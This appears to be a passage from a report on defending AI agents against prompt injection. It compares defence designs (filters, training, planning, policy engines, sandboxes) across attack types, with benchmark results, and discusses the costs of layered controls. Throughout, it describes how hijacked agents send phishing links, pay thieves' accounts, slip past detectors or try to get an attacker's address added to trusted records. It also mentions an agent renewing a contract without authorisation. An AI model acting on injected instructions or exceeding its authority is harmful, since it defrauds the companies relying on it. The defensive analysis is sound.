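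In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues tested two simple rules on AgentDojo's tasks. The first requires the destination of an action, such as an email address or bank account, to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. The second adds a requirement for high-risk actions, such as deleting something: the request must also contain a matching word. The researchers replayed the actions that a fully obedient agent would take. The rules blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that could be assessed (88.9%) and allowed every necessary action in 91 of 97 user tasks.

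The rules blocked 143 of 144 attacks in banking tasks but only 79 of 120 in travel tasks, where some attacks involved only a calendar entry or a hotel review, with no outside destination. In team chat tasks, the rules allowed the agent to send a phishing link to a genuine colleague because the recipient was in the directory.

The destination rule would stop case B if the thief's account wasn't in the directory, but like SPILLWAY's check, it would also block genuine new suppliers. Five of the six tasks that the two rules disrupted had the same problem. They required the agent to invite someone whose address appeared only on a web page.

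### What each design covers

The table combines these comparisons with evidence from earlier sections. "Excluded" means the design makes the attack impossible as long as its trusted components work and its rules are correct. "Reduced" means attacks became less frequent in tests or the design limits some of them. "Not addressed" means the design has no mechanism for the attack or had little effect on it.

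| Defence design | Injected action | Tampered argument | Steered choice | Compromised runtime | Harm from a benign request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and marking | Reduced. AgentSentry stopped all 949 fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks beat most detectors | Reduced if the text argues for the false value (17.0% to 6.6% with DRIFT's cleaner). Not addressed for a plain false number | Not addressed. Text-based defences barely helped in AgentPI | Not addressed. A faked click contains no text to filter | Not addressed. There is no injection to find |
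| Model training | Reduced. 2.0% success within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 | Reduced at best. 11.1% success against Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when the request settled the decision | Not addressed. Over 70% success against GPT-4o-mini in AgentPI | Not addressed. Wrongly labelled group messages fooled all five models in LivePI | Reduced. 40.4% of tasks caused harm with Claude 4.5 Opus, and over 90% with open models |
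| Planning in advance | Excluded for typed calls. On screens, CaMeL-NOVA blocked all 51 injections | Not addressed by the plan. Reduced by rules about values (1.3% success against CaMeL) | Not addressed by the plan. Reduced by COBRA's limits on each branch | Not addressed. The interpreter must work correctly | Not addressed. The plan carries out the request |
| Policy engine in the runtime | Excluded if no rule permits the action, otherwise reduced (39.9% to 1.0% with Progent) | Not addressed by rules about tools. Excluded if a rule checks the value against a trusted record | Not addressed. The rules permit both choices | Not addressed. A hijacked runtime could skip the check | Reduced if a rule covers the harm, such as a ban on sending credentials outside the company |
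| Operating system or browser | Excluded for forbidden operations. CELLMATE blocked 12 of 12 | Not addressed by system-call rules. A browser check could exclude it by comparing the value with a trusted record | Not addressed. Both choices are permitted operations | Reduced. Kernel rules can survive a hijacked runtime but not a hijacked kernel | Reduced. Unsafe outcomes fell from 106 to 28 with ActPlane |
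| Isolated component | Excluded for forbidden destinations and changes. OBPE cut forbidden changes from 5.5% to zero | Not addressed by Airlock. A proxy for typed payments could exclude it with supplier records | Not addressed. Both choices use permitted services | Excluded for forbidden destinations, according to Airlock's design analysis | Reduced. OBPE kept protected data out of the model's input |

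The column for steered choices has the fewest entries. Only COBRA has much evidence of protection there, and that evidence comes from a benchmark by its own designers. Wang and colleagues also found no protection in any of the 41 defence papers against attacks that stop an agent from working.

### Combining the layers

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, starts from the position that "No single control layer can determine that an action is safe." It recommends five layers. For the invoice agent, they might work like this:

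- **The model** plans the payment and asks for help if something looks wrong.
- **A check on tool calls** confirms that the payment belongs to the task.
- **The payment system** enforces the spending limit and the list of supplier accounts.
- **The sandbox and network rules** let the agent reach only the mail service and the bank.
- **Monitoring** alerts someone who can stop the agent and cancel its access.

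The guide distinguishes enforced controls, such as a spending limit that can block a payment, from advisory ones, such as a model that reviews the payment but cannot block it. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. It also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. This makes sense for case B, because the payment system handles the actual account number and a network rule does not.

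Some harmful actions would satisfy every rule about values. In one of the guide's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be allowed, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. OpenAI recommends independent approval for such decisions. The guide gives no test results, so it is not evidence of how well the combination works.

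### What the combination costs

Each layer adds its own mistakes. If five layers each wrongly stopped 2% of tasks, and their mistakes were independent, users would lose almost 10% of their tasks. A company therefore gains most from layers that catch different attacks. In the task-tampering test, DRIFT's action rules added almost no protection beyond its cleaner, but users still lost tasks because of them. OpenAI also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less closely governed tools.

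The delay a layer adds depends mainly on whether it calls a model. In the test by Ali and colleagues, the full set of checks took about 0.1 milliseconds per request, excluding network delays. MELON and Task Shield doubled or tripled the time a task took. Waiting for a person to respond could easily add a longer delay than any of these, but neither LivePI nor AgentPI measured that wait.

Upkeep is harder to estimate and may be the largest burden. OpenAI recommends that companies keep a list of every agent and what it can reach, and review each tool again when it changes. An update may let a connector edit records it could previously only read. Tools also need to be tested together, since one that reads confidential files and another that sends messages can leak data in combination. When something goes wrong, stopping the agent isn't enough, because access tokens it has already received may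 still work.

The trusted records also need protection. Ali and colleagues note that adding newly discovered addresses to the directory would let the agent complete the five chat tasks that their rules disrupted. But a hijacked agent that learned why the system had refused an action could try to get the attacker's address added too. So for the invoice agent, someone has to check each new supplier's account through a channel the attacker doesn't control, and repeat the check whenever a supplier claims to have changed banks.
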